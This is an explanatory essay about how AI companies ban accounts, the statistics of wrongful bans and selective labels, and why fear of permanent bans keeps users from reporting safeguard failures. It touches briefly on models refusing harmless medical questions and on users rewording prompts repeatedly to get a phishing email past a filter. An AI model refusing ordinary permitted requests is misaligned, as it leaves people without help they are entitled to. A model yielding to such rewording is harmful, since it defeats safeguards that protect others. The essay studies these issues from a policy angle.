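# Permanent bans, fear of retaliation and what AI companies learn from users about safety failures

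## How AI companies penalize users and learn about safeguard failures

AI companies such as Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) publish rules for using their models and penalize accounts that break them. A serious breach can lead to a permanent ban. The companies also depend on users to learn when their safeguards fail. When a model turns away a nurse who asks about overdoses, or helps a curious tester write a convincing phishing email, the user may be the only one who knows that the safeguards failed. If that user is afraid of losing the account, the company may never hear about the failure.

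### Safeguards and their two errors

A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harmful use of a company's model. Companies build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Around the model, they add filters, classifiers (programs that score how likely a text is to be harmful) and account rules, such as a lock after repeated flags.

The nurse ran into a false positive, which is harmless use that a safeguard treats as a violation. Banning an innocent account is also a false positive. The phishing email is a false negative, which is harmful use that a safeguard misses. A safeguard that makes too many errors of either kind is miscalibrated.

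Tightening a safeguard usually stops more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. A classifier gives each request a score, and the company picks the score above which it blocks. In a hypothetical example, people send a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. At one cutoff, the classifier blocks 900 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones. When the company lowers the cutoff, the classifier blocks 970 harmful requests and 40,000 harmless ones. Blocking 30,000 more harmless requests to stop 70 more harmful ones is well worth it if those 70 sought help with nerve agents, but not if they asked for crude poems. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the company needs a better classifier, and to build one it needs examples of what the old one got wrong. The company's own logs are of little help in finding mistaken blocks because they record them the same way as correct ones.

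AI companies acknowledge that their safeguards are imprecise. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff review flagged conversations because automated systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Google's *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic work that would otherwise break Google's rules. Such work is hard for a filter to identify because a novelist and a criminal can type the same sentence. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Anthropic also lets some security and life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards, in effect acknowledging that the defaults are too strict for them.

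### The range of penalties

The mildest response is a refusal, which is hardly a penalty. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically blocks the answer or warns the user, and bans accounts only in rare cases of "egregious behavior".

OpenAI sometimes gives users a deadline when it warns them to fix a problem, and it may permanently close the account if they miss it. Anthropic bases its warnings to developers on the amount of violating activity across their whole account, so a developer who builds an app on Claude can be warned for what the app's customers typed.

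The next penalties restrict what an account can do. Anthropic may throttle an account. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company may stop a user from sharing a conversation or hide a custom chatbot the user built. Google's *Abuse monitoring* provides for temporary usage limits, then a temporary suspension, for developers who use Gemini. OpenAI can also temporarily suspend ChatGPT users for safety reasons.

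Google describes termination as a last resort for serious violations, though it may extend to a developer's other Google services. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) let the company end a paid subscription without notice if it believes the user broke the terms, and a user who loses a subscription for a violation gets no refund. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) let the company close or delete an account if the user breaks the terms or if use of the service "could cause risk or harm" to anyone.

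Besides restricting accounts, AI companies may report users to the authorities. All three companies report child sexual abuse material, in the United States usually through the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Anthropic (2026) counted 15,079 such reports in the first half of the year. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations suggest an imminent and credible risk to other people. Anthropic reserves the right to share information about a user with law enforcement at its sole discretion.

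Users don't always start with the mildest penalty. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* comes closest to a step-by-step system, with notices first and restrictions for repeated violations. Anthropic lists warnings, throttling, limits, suspension and termination, but doesn't promise to apply them in any particular order. OpenAI weighs the severity of a violation and the user's history, and aims to cut off access immediately when it finds what it considers a bannable offense.

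The companies also differ in how sure they have to be. OpenAI must "determine" that a breach took place. Google must find a material or repeated breach, or reasonably believe that the user's conduct causes harm or liability. In an older version of its policy, Anthropic reserved the right to act if it learned of a violation, while the current wording asks only for a suspicion that there may have been one. (Anthropic's transparency page from July 2026 still has the older wording, so the change may mean little in practice.)

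Companies have good reasons to be harsh. OpenAI wrote its 2026 statement with mass shootings and bombing attempts in mind, and a company that finds a customer planning an attack should not offer a second chance or explain how it detected the plan. In the European version of its terms of service, Google (2026) promises to give advance notice and reasons where reasonably possible, unless doing so would cause harm, break the law, compromise an investigation or weaken security. But a company applies these rules before it knows which of its suspicions are wrong.

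### How a company hears about failures

News of a failed safeguard can reach a company by several routes, and a ban affects each of them differently.

- Ratings are the quickest. A user presses the thumbs-down button under a bad answer or a needless refusal. The button is part of the product, so it goes when access goes.
- Email and support tickets mostly survive. Anthropic takes reports of inaccurate, biased or harmful output at a dedicated safety address, and anybody with an email account can write to it. OpenAI answers support email during a temporary suspension, on refunds for instance. British users also have a complaint form, and in OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* the company sets itself a target of 10 business days for most reviews.
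- Appeals exist for people under a penalty. Anthropic lets a banned user log in just far enough to reach the form, and OpenAI puts a link in its notice. But the reviewer of an appeal has to settle whether the company was right about one account, which is a narrower matter than whether a filter works.
- Bug bounties pay outsiders for finding flaws. OpenAI runs one, next to an encrypted form for security incidents, and Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages list a model safety bounty and a public route for reporting vulnerabilities. These programs lie outside the ordinary chat account, though it is hard to find flaws in a model that one can no longer use.
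- Researchers measure refusals and test defenses, then send the results to the company or publish them. A ban leaves them free to publish and stops them from testing.
- Public posts remain open on social media. They are less certain on a company's own forum, since OpenAI counts restricting forum access among its penalties.

Public complaints sometimes lead a company to acknowledge a mistake. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Account Deactivated*, the company's support account acknowledged that a known issue had led to the wrongful deactivation of some accounts and asked affected users to open tickets. On Google's developer forum, however, a user posting as MICHELA_BARRASSO, who suspected an automated false positive and had heard nothing since filing an appeal on 2 September, was told that only the official appeal process could review a suspension. The post also mentioned that an independent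 user of the same application had recently had a Gemini project or model disabled. The two cases might be a coincidence, or a filter might be misclassifying the application, and a process that reviews one account at a time is badly suited to determining which.

In most cases, a banned user can still write to the company but can no longer demonstrate the problem. The user can't run the prompt again without access, and the original conversation may be gone too. An engineer can do very little with a report that a model refused a harmless request in June if the sender no longer has the text.

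### Permanent on paper and permanent in practice

An irreversible sanction is a penalty that the user cannot undo in practice, whatever the rules say about appeal. A reversible sanction is one that expires, that the user can work off, or that has a realistic chance of being corrected. OpenAI accepts requests to review closures it calls "permanent", and Anthropic reversed some 42,000 nominally permanent bans in the first half of 2026. A "suspension", however, is irreversible in practice if nobody answers the user's appeal. Four effects do the most to make a penalty irreversible in practice.

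Banned users seem to feel the loss of their data most. Anthropic offers them an export but may restrict it depending on the violation, and its consumer terms allow it to delete the data of a terminated account. Google's *Your account is disabled* explains that the company may refuse a download altogether after certain violations. In *Seeking Advice After ChatGPT Account Deactivation and Pending Privacy Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user who had treated ChatGPT as a kind of personal archive compared the loss to "losing years of my life". After a rejected appeal, the user was waiting to see whether a privacy request would recover the conversations.

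Penalties can extend beyond the account or service where the problem arose. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts. A disabled Google Account shuts its owner out of every Google service, and out of other companies' websites where they sign in with Google. Someone who keeps their email, photos and work documents there can lose access to all of them in a dispute over a chatbot prompt. However, Google may restrict only the AI product, and nothing in its rules suggests that a single bad prompt would lead to someone losing their email. Anthropic may put a whole organization on hold for unusual activity, even while a member's own account remains in good standing.

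OpenAI tries to detect and block new accounts created by people it has banned. According to OpenAI's *Oops! You do not have an account because it has been deleted*, a person can reuse an email address 30 days after deleting an account, but not if OpenAI deactivated the account. OpenAI's *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion* adds that waiting does not restore a deactivated account. Anthropic prohibits getting around a ban through another account, and a colleague who lends a banned person a login also breaks the rules.

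Finally, there may be no human review, or none that the user can detect. OpenAI says that trained people assess flagged activity and that it reviews appeals. Google limits some appeals to two and promises that one of its reviewers will re-evaluate the second. But in the OpenAI thread where the company acknowledged wrongful deactivations, a user reported receiving a ban email on 5 June and then an automated rejection of the appeal. This is one person's account, and nobody outside OpenAI can check how the company handled the case. Still, a user who reads the thread learns that an innocent account can get banned and that an appeal may not help, which is enough to make a ban look irreversible.

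### Retaliation, punishment and silence

Retaliation is a penalty imposed because someone reported a problem. For example, a company retaliates if a user complains that a model refuses ordinary questions about medication and the company closes the account because it is tired of the complaints. A company can also punish a user for conduct that a report revealed. A user might report that an odd phrasing gets the model to explain how to make a poison, and attach the conversation as proof. If the company closes the account because the user got around a safeguard, it is punishing that conduct, and would presumably have done the same if it had found the conversation itself.

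None of the three companies prohibits criticizing a safeguard. The closest rule is OpenAI's warning that misusing the complaints process, such as by submitting "manifestly unfounded notices", may lead to action. A company that receives many junk complaints needs a rule like this, but the rule lets OpenAI decide which complaints are unfounded.

Punishment for conduct that a report reveals is the more realistic worry, because the written rules provide grounds for it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Anthropic forbids jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model produces what its safeguards should prevent) without prior authorization, and Google permits it only within its own testing programs. Evidence that a safeguard missed something it should have blocked (a false negative) is therefore often evidence that the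 user broke the rules. Reporting a mistaken refusal (a false positive) is safer but still carries some risk, because a user convinced that the refusal was a mistake will rephrase the question three or four times, which looks a lot like an attempt to get past the filter to someone reviewing flagged prompts.

When a user rates an answer, for example with a thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the related conversation, and its consumer terms allow it to use feedback however it chooses. The feedback clause gives nervous users no assurance that Anthropic won't search ratings for people to ban, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic does so.

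A user may be unable to tell retaliation from ordinary policy enforcement, because in both cases a ban can follow a complaint and the notice can cite a policy. The two need different remedies. A promise never to retaliate would protect a user banned for complaining about medication questions, but not one banned under a content policy after reporting a poison recipe.

Either fear can produce a chilling effect, in which people give up permitted or useful conduct, such as reporting a fault, because they expect punishment. This can happen even if the company never punishes anyone for reporting, as long as people believe that it might and that they could not recover what they lost.

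Permanent bans would reduce useful reports about faulty safeguards only if the people who could make those reports have accounts they can't easily give up and believe that speaking up makes losing them more likely. Bans may not have this effect. Most people who get a silly refusal may move on whether or not they risk a ban, and many banned accounts may belong to spammers or to people who signed up from unsupported countries, whose reports would have taught the company little about its filters.

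## What a company stops learning when it bans an account

A company can't easily tell how many of the users it bans are spammers and how many did nothing wrong, because a ban cuts off much of the evidence that would distinguish them.

Anthropic runs classifiers alongside conversations with Claude. According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), these are also Claude models, each set up to detect a particular kind of violation. Suppose a nurse asks Claude how much insulin would kill an adult, a classifier scores the question as a likely sign of planned harm, and the company closes the account. If the account had stayed open, the nurse might have pasted in a ward protocol the next morning, or asked how to treat a patient who had injected too much. A reviewer who saw either message would have known that the classifier was wrong. The ban prevents the nurse from sending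 them, so the company is left with a record of a question about a lethal dose followed by a ban.

The nurses who still have accounts are the ones who never asked such a question or happened to word it in a way the classifier let pass. If the company surveys its current users about needless refusals and bans, it hears only from people it hasn't banned. Researchers who study bans have the same problem. *The Great Ban* (2024) followed members of communities that Reddit, a discussion site, had shut down all at once, and compared their activity elsewhere on the site before and after the shutdown. The later data contained nothing about the 2,577 members who had left Reddit. Those members could have stayed, because Reddit had closed their communities, whereas a company that closes accounts loses data on everyone it bans.

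The gap does more damage when the company trains its next classifier. If it treats every ban as a proven violation, the nurse's question goes into the training data as an example of harmful use, and the new classifier learns the old one's mistake. If it trains only on accounts that are still open, it has hardly any examples of harmless questions about lethal doses, because it banned the people who asked them.

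### Selective labels

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the true answer that a classifier tries to predict, such as whether an account was used for something harmful. Labels are selective when the decision-maker's choices determine which of them it sees.

Lenders have had this problem for much longer than AI companies. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains that a bank learns whether someone will repay a loan only by making it, and an employer learns how well someone works only by hiring them. The bank can therefore tell from its records which loans it should have refused, but not which refusals were mistakes. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields where researchers have found the problem, including medical testing, child welfare, financial auditing and social media moderation.

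*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the problem with learning only from accepted cases. The decision-maker sees outcomes only for people whose scores reach a threshold, so the old model determines who is in the accepted group. A new model fitted to that group will be used to score everyone, including the kinds of people the old model always rejected. The population may also change in response to the model, as when chat users learn which words to avoid.

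Pollsters who hear from too few young people often correct the sample by giving each young respondent more weight. But De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail with selective labels, even when the records contain everything that influenced the decision. If a classifier closes every account whose user asks about lethal doses, no open account resembles the nurse's, so there is none to give more weight. Correction is even harder when the records are incomplete. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a judge who knows things about a defendant that are not in the data. Similarly, a reviewer at an AI company might ban an account partly because of its payment history, and an engineer who later sees only the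 prompts would misunderstand why the reviewer banned it.

A company can recover some of the missing information. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' judgments where the experts consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this idea in simulations of a child maltreatment hotline, where an outcome becomes known only if a screener takes up the case. Hiding the other outcomes made every method worse except one that only predicted the screener's decision. A method that combined outcomes with expert judgments did best in all but one type of simulation. An AI company might have several reviewers separately assess banned accounts whose users asked about overdoses, and label the whole group harmless if the reviewers nearly always agree that it is. However, reviewers will also agree if they share a prejudice.

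A company can also learn from disagreement among its reviewers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) considers cases assigned more or less at random to people who apply different rules. Lenient decision-makers accept some cases that strict ones would have rejected, so the outcomes of those cases can be observed. An AI company could assign flagged accounts to its reviewers at random and track what happens on the accounts that lenient reviewers leave open.

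The company could also deliberately leave a few flagged accounts open to see what their users do, much as a bank can lend to some applicants below its cutoff to see whether they repay. Unlike the bank, which risks its own money, the company would be risking other people's safety. That may be tolerable for accounts flagged over crude jokes but not over nerve agents.

An AI company has one advantage over the bank, which has no repayments to examine after it refuses a loan. A ban for misuse normally follows something the user typed, and the company can reread it for as long as it keeps the data. A reviewer can therefore judge whether the user broke the rules, but can't find out what the user would have done next.

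An AI company learns less than a bank does about the accounts it leaves open. A bank soon finds out when a borrower stops paying, but a user who gets a working phishing email out of a model has no reason to tell the company.

### How an accurate classifier produces many wrong bans

Even a classifier with low error rates can ban a lot of innocent people if violators are rare. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 accounts, 1% of which belong to violators. Its classifier flags 95% of the violators' accounts and 0.5% of the innocent ones, and the company bans every flagged account.

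| | Banned | Left open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Innocent accounts | 4,950 | 985,050 | 990,000 |
| All accounts | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 14,450 bans, 4,950 (34%) are of innocent users. The share is this high, even though an innocent user has only a 1 in 200 chance of being banned, because there are 99 innocent accounts for every violator.

The result depends heavily on how common violators are. If they make up 10% of accounts, the same classifier produces 95,000 correct bans and 4,500 wrong ones, so fewer than 5% of bans are wrong. If they make up 0.1%, it produces 950 correct bans and 4,995 wrong ones, so 84% are wrong. If a company drives violators away, a larger share of its bans will therefore be wrong unless it also improves the classifier.

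A good classifier can still have a false positive rate of 0.5% per account, because each message a user sends is another chance for an error. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and one flag is enough for a ban, someone who sends 500 harmless messages has about a 0.5% chance of losing the account. Using ten classifiers, each for a different kind of harm, could raise that to nearly 5%. Companies can reduce the risk by requiring repeated flags or a human check before a ban.

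Suppose that 5% of the wrongly banned users appeal and half of them win. (The next section discusses why so few might appeal.) About 248 appeal and the company overturns about 124 bans, under 1% of all the bans it made. A manager who measured error by successful appeals would conclude that more than 99% of the bans were right, when the true figure is 66%. More than 4,800 innocent users are still locked out.

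### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic has published how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned in each of the last four half-years. The appeal rate is appeals divided by bans, and the overturn rate is successful appeals divided by appeals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeal rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
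| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous half-year. Appeals grew about as fast as bans, but successful appeals grew about 25-fold, so the share of appeals that succeeded rose from roughly 3% to roughly 11%.

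The rise could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes. A faulty classifier might have banned many innocent users, most of whom won their appeals. It could also mean that reviewers became more willing to reverse bans, or that Anthropic cleared a backlog of old cases. Or the kinds of bans may have changed. Someone banned for living in an unsupported country, for example, may find it easier to prove the company wrong than someone banned over an ambiguous conversation. Anthropic doesn't break these totals down by reason, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

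Anthropic's ban totals may not all count the same thing. For 2024 and the first half of 2025, Anthropic described bans as a response to violations of its usage policy. For the second half of 2025, it added violations of its consumer and commercial terms and of its policy on supported regions. Anthropic may have been banning people on those grounds all along and only mentioned them later, or the later totals may include accounts that the earlier ones left out.

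Neither rate shows how many bans were wrong. The appeal rate depends on who gets banned and on how many of them are innocent. Someone who registers a thousand fake accounts to send spam will probably abandon them when they stop working rather than appeal, which lowers the overall rate. If a large share of the 11.4 million were such accounts, the appeal rate among ordinary customers could be many times higher than 3.5%.

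The overturn rate covers only people who appeal. In the example above, 248 innocent users appeal and 124 of them win. If every violator who appeals loses, the overturn rate is 36% when 1% of the banned violators appeal and 6% when 20% of them do. The classifier and the bans are the same in both cases, and about a third of the bans are wrong.

The figures allow a rough lower limit on the share of bans that were wrong. If all 42,000 reversals in early 2026 corrected mistakes rather than showing leniency, at least about 0.4% of the bans from that half-year were wrong (ignoring appeals that carried over from one period to the next). The figures barely constrain the upper limit. The published totals fit an error rate of 1%, which would mean that Anthropic mistakenly banned 114,000 accounts and appeals corrected more than a third of those errors, but they also fit a rate of 10%, which would mean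 1.14 million mistaken bans, with fewer than 4% corrected on appeal.

No comparable totals for ChatGPT or Gemini turned up, although OpenAI or Google may have published some. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report on their moderation, but Google's report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, not Gemini. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing any figures that outsiders can use in calculations.

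### What a random audit would measure

A company could estimate how many of its bans are wrong by checking a random sample of them, which would include people who never appealed. It would not need to review all 11.4 million cases, because a sample's precision depends on its size and hardly at all on the total number of bans.

If reviewers check 400 randomly chosen bans, the margin of error is at most about 5 percentage points at the 95% confidence level pollsters normally use. In the worked example, they would expect to find about 137 wrong bans among the 400 and estimate that between 30% and 39% of all bans were wrong. That is precise enough to tell a company whether it has a serious problem. To halve the margin, the company would have to check four times as many bans.

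The reviewers should not know which accounts the company banned, because a person who knows will tend to look for the violation that justified the ban. The company can mix the 400 banned accounts with 400 that it left open and remove the classifier's scores and any sign of the outcome. Two reviewers then independently judge every account against the written rules. If each reviewer spends 15 minutes per account, the audit takes 400 hours of work, a small amount for a company that received 398,000 appeals in six months.

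A company that wants to know whether its content classifiers are miscalibrated should draw its whole sample of 400 from the bans those classifiers caused, and do so before it deletes the conversations. If 90% of all bans concerned fake accounts and unsupported regions, a sample of 400 from all bans would include only about 40 that resulted from something a user asked the model, and the margin of error for those would be about 15 points.

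An audit can't recover context that was never in the conversation. Two careful reviewers might read the nurse's question about insulin and both uphold the ban. The audit would then count a wrong ban as correct, so it could underestimate wrong bans on topics where professionals and criminals ask the same questions. The company could reduce this error by inviting the sampled users to explain themselves, though some won't reply.

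The company also learns nothing about violators the classifier missed by checking its bans. To learn about them, it needs to sample accounts it left open. A simple random sample is inefficient because violators are rare, holding only about one in 2,000 open accounts in the worked example.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) shows a better way, using posts from the social network Bluesky. The researchers used posts that Bluesky had moderated, 1,000 random posts, and the 1,000 unmoderated posts closest in meaning to moderated ones, which were likely to include harmful posts that Bluesky had missed. To test for false positives, they added 1,000 posts from verified organizations, which should rarely post anything harmful. An AI company could likewise examine open accounts whose conversations resemble those that led to bans, and accounts belonging to hospitals or universities.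 Outsiders could build the Bluesky test because Bluesky's posts and moderation labels are public, but chatbot conversations are private, so the company would have to run the audit itself or give an outside auditor access.

### How long a mistake can last

In the summer of 2026, the chat platform Discord admitted that it had been banning innocent people for weeks. Discord flags uploaded images that resemble known harmful material. This sometimes catches harmless pictures, so an employee is supposed to review each flagged image while the user's uploads are paused. According to the company's statement, quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, a bug banned the accounts instead. The same bug kept the bans in place after employees cleared the users.

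The bug wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts between May and the end of June or early July, and then about 200 more over one weekend. Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the bans affected about 0.004% of them, too few to show up in any general measure of how well the platform was working.

Public complaints seem to have exposed the problem. The 200 people banned that weekend had posted images that looked like grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. According to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, the controversy began when a user called tallcowyt pointed out the pattern on X and claimed to have been permanently suspended for child sexual abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) quotes a report in The Verge that Discord's statement followed a week of such complaints, and Dellinger (2026),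 in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, writes that the weekend's bans "finally got the company's attention". The timing suggests that Discord's engineers weren't already investigating, though they might have been.

The earlier 8,200 bans went on for weeks without causing a comparable outcry. According to Discord's chief technology officer, they involved other kinds of harmless images, so each victim saw one inexplicable ban and had no obvious way to connect it to the others. With the grids, people had a pattern they could describe in a sentence and others could confirm, and they did this on a site where Discord couldn't ban them.

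Discord's own employees had looked at the images and decided that the users were innocent, whereas a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. But nobody at Discord checked whether the accounts had reopened. A daily count of cleared users who were still banned would have exposed the bug almost immediately, because the number should have been close to zero.

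A random audit might have missed the bug. If it had caused 1% of Discord's bans, a sample of 400 would have had a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If it had caused 0.1%, the chance would have been only 33%. Audits measure common errors well, but complaints can expose a rare one if the people affected are able and willing to complain. Discord apologized, said that it "should have caught this sooner" and announced that it had restored everyone, though Windows Central noticed that a note added by X users disputed this.

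OpenAI discovered a mistake of its own much faster. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) preserves the company's updates from 5 and 6 June 2026. OpenAI began investigating login problems at 13:26 UTC and acknowledged less than two hours later that it had incorrectly suspended some accounts. At 20:53 it said everyone affected should have received an email, but 26 minutes later it was finding more people it had missed. It closed the incident the next morning, almost 17 hours after it began, without saying how many accounts it had suspended.

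The speed probably had a lot to do with the mistake causing login problems, which also affected OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Login problems look like a technical failure, and companies watch for those around the clock. A classifier that wrongly bans a few nurses every day causes no outage, so this monitoring could miss it.

An individual appeal may not have helped even during an incident that OpenAI had recognized. The forum user mentioned earlier received the ban email on 5 June, and the appeal got an automated rejection. If that ban was part of the same incident, OpenAI's appeal process upheld a suspension that its engineers already knew, or would soon learn, was a mistake.

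## Why a user who fears a ban keeps quiet

The user who pointed out the pattern in Discord's wrongful bans claimed to have already lost an account. Someone who still has an account risks more by complaining, and may decide that a faulty safeguard isn't worth reporting.

### When a report is worth the risk

In a simple model, a user reports a problem when b > qL. Here b is the benefit the user expects from reporting, minus the effort of writing the report. L is what the user would lose through a penalty, and q is how much the user thinks reporting raises the chance of one. A ban that would happen without the report doesn't count toward q.

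The loss depends on how much the user values the account and how long the penalty lasts. Let v be how much more the account is worth to the user each month than the next best option, so v is close to zero for someone who could immediately switch to an equally good chatbot. People generally care less about a benefit the longer they have to wait for it, so each month of waiting multiplies the value by a discount factor, d, slightly below 1. The loss from a permanent ban is then v + vd + vd² + … = v/(1 − d). The loss from a suspension of T months is only the first T terms of that sum, or v(1 − d^T)/(1 − d).

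Suppose that v is 100 (in dollars or any other unit), d is 0.99, and the user believes there is a 2% chance that reporting leads to a penalty. The user would lose 10,000 from a permanent ban, so the expected loss from reporting is 200. The user would lose 100 from a one-month suspension, so the expected loss is 2. If b is 5, the user reports when the penalty is a one-month suspension but keeps quiet when it is a permanent ban.

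A useful report could plausibly bring the user a benefit of 5. If fixing the safeguard would make the account worth 1 more each month, the fix is worth 100 to the user in the long run, so a 5% chance that the report leads to the fix is worth 5.

| Penalty | Loss (L) | Expected cost when q = 2% | Highest q at which the user still reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 100 | 2.00 | 5% |
| Two months | 199 | 3.98 | 2.5% |
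| Three months | 297 | 5.94 | 1.7% |
| One year | 1,136 | 22.72 | 0.44% |
| Permanent | 10,000 | 200.00 | 0.05% |

The 2% is an assumption, and the real risk could be far lower. But for a user to speak up under a permanent ban, they have to believe the risk is below 1 in 2,000, and hardly anyone can tell a risk of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in 200. So a user who merely thinks a ban is possible may keep quiet.

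The formula probably understates the difference between the two penalties. A banned user may also lose years of saved conversations, which a suspended user gets back. And many people would rather accept a small certain loss than a small risk of a huge one, even if the two are equal on average.

### What an appeal changes

If the user expects to win an appeal with probability s, and winning restores the account immediately, the expected loss from a permanent ban falls to (1 − s)v/(1 − d). If s is 10.6%, the share of appeals that succeeded at Anthropic in early 2026, the expected loss from reporting falls from 200 to about 179. If s is 50%, it falls to 100. For the user with a benefit of 5, reporting would be worthwhile only if the chance of winning an appeal were above 97.5%.

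A 50% chance of winning an appeal changes the decision only for users whose benefit from speaking up is between 100 and 200. If the risk of a ban is small, appeals matter more to users with modest benefits. At a risk of 0.08%, a permanent ban adds an expected loss of 8, which is enough to keep the user in the example quiet. An appeal that succeeds half the time cuts that loss to 4, and the user would then speak up.

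The speed of an appeal also matters. If the user is certain to win but has to wait three months, they lose as much as they would from a three-month suspension. The expected loss is 5.94, and the user still keeps quiet.

The average success rate of ban appeals is a poor guide for someone thinking about reporting a fault. An innocent user may have much better odds than average, but a user who broke a rule while finding the fault may have worse odds, because a fair reviewer who applies the rules as written would uphold the ban.

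### Reports that incriminate the sender

To show that a model gave a harmful answer, a user has to hand over the prompt that produced it. An engineer can't tell from the answer alone what went wrong, or even that the model wrote it. The same prompt may get a refusal one day and an answer the next, so the engineer may need the whole conversation and a count of the failed attempts.

A tester might ask for a phishing email in thirteen ways and get one on the thirteenth. The most useful report includes all thirteen prompts, because they show the engineer which wordings the safeguard catches and which one it misses. They also show whoever enforces the rules that the tester tried thirteen times to get a phishing email. The tester could leave out the twelve failures or describe the method only in general terms, but the report would then be less useful. Writing from an anonymous email address may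 not protect the tester much, because a company that keeps its logs could search them for the prompt and find the account that sent it.

Users can report some harmful outputs without risking a ban because their prompts were harmless. For example, a student might ask for help with chemistry homework and get unrequested instructions for making a poison gas.

Complaints about overblocking are also safer to make than the tester's report. The nurse who asked about insulin can show the company a harmless prompt that its classifier has already flagged, so her complaint gives it little new evidence against her, and her explanation may clear up a suspicion it already had. She also gains more from a fix than the tester does, because she wants her questions answered and the tester has no use for a model that refuses to write phishing emails.

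Suppose the nurse puts the risk of a permanent ban at 0.02% and the tester puts it at 2%. Even if reporting has a benefit of 5 for both, the nurse, whose expected loss is 2, reports, and the tester, whose expected loss is 200, doesn't. With a hundred users of each kind, the company receives a hundred complaints that its safeguards are too strict and none that they are too lax. If it adjusted them in response to these complaints, it would loosen them. Companies have other ways to find harmful output, including their own testers and bug bounties, but they should expect ordinary users' reports to be lopsided.

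A company can't solve this by excusing every violation that a user reports, because someone who wanted phishing emails could then get them and file a report after each one to avoid a ban.

### Fear of a mistaken penalty

The idea of a chilling effect comes from American constitutional law. The Supreme Court used it in the 1950s and 1960s to strike down overreaching anti-communist laws, and also in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel suit against a newspaper. Justice William Brennan reasoned that if critics of officials had to prove every factual claim or pay damages, they would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" and hold back even criticism they knew was true.

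The legal scholar Frederick Schauer turned this into a general theory in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). He distinguished deterring unlawful conduct, which is the purpose of a law, from deterring lawful speech. People who know their speech is lawful may still keep quiet, because courts make mistakes, rules are vague and a legal defense costs money. A rational speaker therefore fears, in Schauer's words, "that lawful conduct may nonetheless be punished".

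Schauer considered the chilling effect a branch of decision theory, and the formula above is a version of his account. The term qL is what the economist Isaac Ehrlich and the legal scholar Richard Posner had earlier called an "expected punishment cost", in a 1974 passage about vague criminal laws.

The nurse fits Schauer's theory well. She has done nothing wrong, but she knows that a classifier or a reviewer could decide otherwise. The tester fits less well, because companies prohibit unauthorized jailbreaking and want to deter it. But they don't prohibit reporting a jailbreak that worked, and the penalty for jailbreaking deters those reports too. A company may want fewer jailbreaks and still be worse off without the reports.

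Schauer also assumed that more speech is good for society. Nobody would apply that assumption to every prompt about nerve agents. A company can therefore accept his explanation of why people keep quiet without agreeing that it should tolerate more of what they might type.

### Following the crowd

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney thinks Schauer misunderstood why people hold back. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) cites decades of research in which people rarely knew the law and often didn't weigh drawbacks against benefits. One review of the evidence on criminal deterrence described the effects as "modest to negligible". Penney also found signs of a chilling effect on people reading an encyclopedia, even though this was legal and nobody faced punishment for it.

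In Penney's theory, a chilling effect is a form of conformity. People who are unsure how to act do what they believe others would do in their place. Penney draws on a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who put people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The light only seemed to move. People who watched alone gave widely varying answers. When they watched in groups of three and answered aloud, their estimates converged, and they kept to the group's estimate when they later watched alone.

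Rules seem to work in a similar way. In experiments by Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel, which Penney also cites, people who faced an ambiguous law relied mainly on social norms to decide what to do, and they relied on them more as the law became more ambiguous.

A chatbot user who has found a fault and is unsure whether the company wants to hear about it may look at what other users do. If the company's forum is full of people who lost their accounts, and nobody there describes being thanked for reporting a jailbreak, the user will probably conclude, without needing to estimate q or L, that sensible people keep such things to themselves. The same tendency to follow other users could produce more reports in a community where members routinely send their findings to the company, or more public jailbreaks in one where members admire them.

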